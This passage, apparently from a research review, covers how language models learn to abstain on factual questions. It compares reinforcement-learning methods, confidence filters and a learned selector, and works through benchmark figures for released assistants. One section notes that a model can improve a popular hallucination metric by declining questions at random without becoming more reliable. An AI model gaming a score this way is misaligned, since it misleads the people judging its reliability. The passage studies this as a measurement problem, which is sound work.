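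Che and colleagues propose training the model to always answer and state its confidence, with rewards for both correctness and honest confidence. RLCR, described earlier, rewards a model in this way. Because the model always states a confidence, it cannot avoid the training signal by abstaining. They would apply a confidence threshold only when people use the model.

Zhang and colleagues put a filter behind a model that had already learned to abstain, Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes beat accuracy training with a filter at low coverage, but it did worse near TruthRL's own coverage. A filter can only remove answers, so it can't recover those that TruthRL has already replaced with "I don't know".

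### A learned selector

Terven and colleagues kept the answers of Qwen3-14B fixed and trained a selector, an add-on to the same model, to choose among them. They collected and graded four of the model's answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained the selector to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer was right. They compared the selector with a P(True) filter on the original model and calibrated both on another 500 TriviaQA questions.

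They also trained four versions of the model with reinforcement learning to answer or write "IDK". The table gives averages over two thresholds, 0.65 and 0.85, that they had not used in this training, with scores from their threshold rule described at the start:

| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | Natural Questions score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
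| Calibrated P(True) filter | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | | 0 | 0% | |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. At a threshold of 0.65, both answered about 40% of the questions, with a risk of 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Both chose from the same answers, so this difference comes entirely from better selection. The AUROC was 0.85 for the selector and 0.78 for the filter.

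Most of the rise in coverage comes from the stricter threshold, where the filter released 0.1% of answers (two out of 2,000) and the selector released 21%. More labels alone would not have helped the filter. Refitting its P(True) score with the selector's 8,000 graded answers barely changed the result, because rescaling a single score cannot improve how it ranks answers.

The best reinforcement-learning version had higher coverage and lower risk than the filter, but a lower score. Its coverage fell by only 2 points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. About 78% of its answers were right, so answering gained points at 0.65 but lost them at 0.85. The filter scored better because it almost stopped answering at 0.85, where errors carried a larger penalty.

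The comparisons between reinforcement-learning versions were inconclusive. Making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the score by 0.036 on average (99% interval −0.022 to 0.084), but it helped in two training runs and hurt in the third. Three runs of each version are too few to tell whether the change helps.

### When the questions change

The selector's success did not carry over fully to Natural Questions. It ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.79, much better than the original filter's 0.65, but scored below a system that never answers. The threshold of 0.65 should have limited it to answers with at least a 65% chance of being right, but only 54% of the answers it released were correct, so the calibration from TriviaQA had made it overconfident.

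Some of those errors were grading mistakes. Human review of 150 replies from both question sets found 40 correct answers that exact matching had rejected. Correcting the reviewed cases raised the selector's score on Natural Questions from −0.012 to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero, so it is unclear whether the selector was better than always abstaining.

Zhang and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same question set, so their results do not show how well a probe works on unfamiliar questions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach give a reason for caution. They compared a separate classifier, trained to judge an accuracy-trained model's answers, with models trained to state their own confidence, using either RLCR or the researchers' method, CARE. CARE pools the answers to many questions and finds the confidence thresholds that would keep errors within several limits. It then rewards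 the model for placing right answers above these thresholds and wrong answers below them.

They report the largest share of questions that each method could answer with at most 5% errors, using Qwen2.5 7B:

| Training questions | Test questions | Separate classifier | RLCR | CARE |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | Maths | 33.6% | 0.8% | 42.4% |
| Maths | Knowledge and reasoning | 1.5% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
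| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 14.2% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| HotpotQA | Other sets | 6.0% | 12.3% | 23.6% |

The classifier did well on maths but almost failed on other subjects. The measure penalises methods that state confidence in round numbers, since a few errors among the answers tied at the highest confidence can reduce coverage to zero. Over the whole curve for maths, the classifier and CARE performed almost equally, with areas of 12.8 and 12.5 (lower is better).

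Rodriguez and Rohrbach's results support training a model's confidence, but not relying on the model to decide in its replies whether to abstain, since CARE still needs an outside threshold for that decision.

### How far the analogy with RLHF goes

These experiments bear directly on models after RLHF because Zhang and colleagues started with models already trained as assistants. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, had gone through rounds of SFT and DPO. Semantic entropy still identified its wrong answers about as well as TruthRL did, so preference training had not destroyed the signal that semantic entropy relies on. The experiments did not include the base models, where that signal might have been stronger.

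The finding about confidence scores probably also applies to RLHF. Any training that changes a model's probabilities can make an old score or threshold unreliable, but an operator can refit the score on newly graded answers. The reward model can also serve as a filter, as in GopherCite. GopherCite's raters had a quotation to check, however, and an ordinary reward model that favours confident wording would make a less reliable filter.

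The analogy with RLHF fails because TruthRL and accuracy training improve mainly by rewarding answers that match an answer key, while RLHF rewards answers that people prefer. Preference optimisation left Tülu 3's accuracy on PopQA almost unchanged. If accuracy stays the same, only better ranking can raise the curve.

Preference training could lower answering ability if raters reward persuasive errors. In the 100-question example, suppose the filter withholds answers to the same 30 questions, but RLHF corrects two of the remaining answers and makes six correct ones wrong. Errors rise from 16 to 20, and the error rate among the 70 answers rises from 22.9% to 28.6%, although the filter is as good at choosing what to withhold as before.

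## Evidence from released models

The leading chat assistants now decline more of the factual questions they would get wrong than they did in late 2025, although some new releases decline fewer. Because these are finished products, the results reflect a developer's whole training process, not RLHF alone. They are also hard to interpret because a model can improve its score on a popular measure by declining questions at random.

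### How the tests score a declined question

SimpleQA counts declined questions separately from incorrect answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as many correct answers and few incorrect ones, but doesn't specify how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid an incorrect one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) does set a fixed penalty for wrong answers. It introduced a set of 6,000 questions for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main result, now called the net score, is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declining scores zero, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so this is the threshold rule with t = 0.5.

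The test's "hallucination rate" is easier to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Of the questions that a model does not get right, the hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model that gets 56% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 88% is therefore wrong on 88% of the remaining 44%, or about 39% of all questions.

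Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions and then learns to decline half of those. It might choose them at random, or it might choose mostly questions it would get wrong:

| Behaviour | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Accuracy when answering | Net score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 53% | 5 |
| Declines half at random | 250 | 225 | 525 | 30% | 53% | 2.5 |
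| Declines mostly errors | 350 | 125 | 525 | 19% | 74% | 22.5 |

Declining questions at random cuts the hallucination rate by two thirds but makes the remaining answers no more reliable. Here, a fall in the net score helps reveal this problem. But the net score would rise for a model that is wrong more often than right, because declining at random moves any net score towards zero.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more facts. If the original model learned to answer the 50 declined questions correctly, its rate would rise from 90% to 100%, even though it made no additional errors.

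### o4-mini and GPT-5 on SimpleQA

OpenAI's web page on *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, with figures from the GPT-5 system card. The last four rows follow from the first three:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Accuracy when answering | 24% | 46% |
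| Hallucination rate, as in AA-Omniscience | 99% | 33% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (an error costs 1) | −51 | −4 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (an error costs 3) | −201 | −56 |

The older model would rank first on right answers alone, even though it makes almost three times as many errors. The newer model scores higher than the older one at both thresholds, but still lower than a system that declines every question. It would beat that system only at a threshold below 46%.

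Answering fewer questions accounts for more than half of the gain from −51 to −4. If o4-mini declined questions at random until it answered 48 of 100, it would get about 12 right and 36 wrong, for a score of −25 at t = 0.5. The rest of the gain must come from better answers, better choices about which questions to decline, or both.

Judging how well gpt-5-thinking-mini chooses which questions to decline would require knowing how many it would get right if it had to answer them all. If it would get 24 of 100 right, like o4-mini, then it could have answered only 2 of the 52 declined questions correctly, and its selection was nearly perfect. If it would get 35 right, it gave up 13 right answers, and 75% of the declined questions were errors avoided. If it would get 46 right, its selection was no better than chance. The last case seems unlikely, since the model would have to answer almost twice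 as many questions correctly as o4-mini, but the published figures are consistent with all three.

Reasoning ability does not explain the difference either. In early SimpleQA tests, OpenAI found that o1-mini and o1-preview declined to answer more often than GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it does not know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost no questions.

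### The trend since 2025

When the AA-Omniscience test began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave right answers barely more often than wrong ones. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI models did well mainly because they got more questions right.

The hallucination rates below for the 2025 models come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The 38-point drop in that rate from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The other figures are from Artificial Analysis, including those in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

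| Developer | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon (newer question set) | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 81% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 64% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 73% |

Google's newer model seems to decline questions selectively rather than at random. On a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%. Combined with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that errors per 1,000 questions fell from about 387 to 225, while right answers fell only from 560 to 550. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have removed about 100 right answers. As with OpenAI's small models, the newer model might also have known more, in which case it would be less selective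 than these figures suggest.

GPT-6 Astra got 4 percentage points more questions right than GPT-5.6 Sol. Given that gain and the two models' hallucination rates, the number of wrong answers must have fallen by at least 47%, whatever the starting accuracy. Declining questions at random cannot produce this result, because it reduces right answers as well as wrong ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been worse than GPT-5.1 on this measure, so OpenAI's models did not improve steadily.

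Anthropic's models went from caution towards answering more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Opus 5 tends to answer more often when it is uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Per 1,000 questions, the published rates imply these results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score at t = 0.5, per 100 | Score at t = 0.75, per 100 |
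|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 654 | 220 | 126 | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 672 | 238 | 90 | 43 | −4 |

Fable 5.1 gave 18 more right answers and 18 more wrong ones, which cancel out at t = 0.5. For a user who gives errors more weight, the newer model is slightly worse. Anthropic reports the same pattern in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. On factual questions without search, that model abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

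Anthropic also uses a net score for its own set of hard questions, 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Its net score is 33, but at t = 0.75 it would be −21. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 40 in June, seven points above the previous leader, but the September figures imply 43. The three-point difference may come from a new run or a different setting for how long the model reasons.

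### The latest results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, removing questions that had become too easy. Most models therefore score lower than before, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. No OpenAI model is among the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

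Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has a much lower hallucination rate. One can reconstruct the rest of their results from the definitions:

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 586 | 680 |
| Wrong | 46 | 220 |
| Declined or partly right | 368 | 100 |
| Accuracy when answering | 93% | 76% |
| Score at t = 0.5, per 100 | 54 | 46 |
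| Score at t = 0.75, per 100 | 45 | 2 |
| Score at t = 0.9, per 100 | 17 | −130 |

The better choice of model depends on how much harm an error would do. Someone who can easily check answers may prefer Fable 5.1 for its 94 extra correct answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be far better for anyone who has to act on an answer without checking it.

Even so, the figures do not show that Gemini 4 Carbon has the better accuracy-rejection curve, because each model contributes only one point. An operator could add a confidence filter to Fable 5.1 and withhold another 268 answers. If 174 of these (65%) were wrong, the filtered system would match Gemini 4 Carbon's results exactly. That rate is plausible, because a semantic-entropy filter exceeded it on TriviaQA in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, though from a somewhat higher starting error rate. It is unknown whether a filter could rank Fable 5.1's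 answers that well.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It is not among the top three for net score, so its net score is at most about 46, which means it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It very rarely gives a wrong answer, but it gives at least 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon.

Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index now gives developers some reason to train for caution, unlike right-or-wrong grading, which rewards any guess. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With Gemini 4 Carbon's results, answering one more question would raise the model's score only if the answer had more than about a 58% chance of being right.

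When a model already answers almost everything, the combined index can fall even if the model gets more questions right. If Fable 5.1 had correctly answered ten of the questions it declined, its hallucination rate would have risen from 69% to 71%, slightly lowering the index. The net score does not have this defect.

Familiarity with the questions probably does not explain the ranking. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. If developers had trained on the public questions, scores on those would probably be higher than on the private ones.

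### Everyday questions

Most people do not ask an assistant hard exam-style questions with search switched off. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

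To avoid such errors, it would often be better for a model to say which country a rule applies to, or warn that a figure may have changed, than to answer "I don't know." A test that counts only right, wrong and declined replies does not measure this kind of partial caution well.

A filter based on semantic entropy might catch an answer that changes from day to day, but not an error the model repeats every time, such as giving the English rule as the rule for the whole UK.

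In a separate trial on false claims circulating online, Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it tested wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. An assistant's answers can therefore improve when new pages appear on the web, without any change in how it assesses its own knowledge. The error count can't be converted to an error rate without the number of correct replies.

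Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, which found that people tend to follow incorrect advice from automated systems because they overlook warning signs or trust the system's judgement above their own. A faint hedge in an otherwise fluent answer may therefore protect users less than an explicit refusal to answer.

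### Why these results cannot isolate RLHF

Outsiders have access only to the finished versions of the leading commercial assistants, not to earlier checkpoints. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, or two generations of Gemini, may not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models may differ in pretraining data, size and every later stage of training.

Those later stages can also have opposing effects on abstention. A developer might train the same model with preference data that favours helpful answers, rewards that penalise wrong ones, and examples of "I don't know". Any of these could explain an improvement in the finished assistant, and RLHF might even have reduced that improvement.

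Developers' statements about abstention mostly describe their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that expressing uncertainty is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. This statement does not describe the reward used in training. Google's remark about refusal data for Gemma 2 gives a little more detail about training, but it does not say how much each training stage contributed.

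System cards can answer such questions, and developers sometimes revise them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had constructed after training, and how one of them related to the training itself. The same information about factual questions would show whether a model had been trained on similar ones. Readers also have to check which version of a result they are citing, since Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed some of the model's figures after launch.

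Test conditions also affect the results. Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience without tools, whereas many assistants can search the web. In its tests of Claude Fable 5, a fallback sent safety-flagged questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so some answers credited to Fable 5 came from a model with different training. The fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, and AA-Omniscience was among the tests where it was most common.

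Chance also affects the scores, but less. Each model answers each of version 1.1's 3,000 questions once. Fable 5.1's net score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its 2-point deficit to Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. The 8-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to attribute to chance.

### What would allow a curve

The most useful addition would be a second run in which the model has to answer every question. For each question, the developer could publish the answer's grade, a confidence score and whether the model had declined when allowed to. Anyone could then sort the answers by confidence and draw the accuracy-rejection curve. The grades on declined questions would also show how many of them the model could have answered correctly, the number missing from OpenAI's comparison of its two small models.

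Developers could release this file without releasing the model's weights or even the questions. The confidence score might be the probability the model assigns to its answer, P(True), or the share of repeated samples that agree, as long as the developer said which.

Outside testers could produce much of this evidence themselves. They could ask each model the 3,000 questions ten times, instruct it always to answer, and compute a score from how often its answers agree. This would take 30,000 replies per model and cost about ten times as much as the present test, but it would work even when a developer hides token probabilities.

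That would give a curve for the finished assistant. To measure RLHF's effect, the developer would have to run the same questions, with the same prompt and the same kind of score, on the checkpoints immediately before and after preference training.
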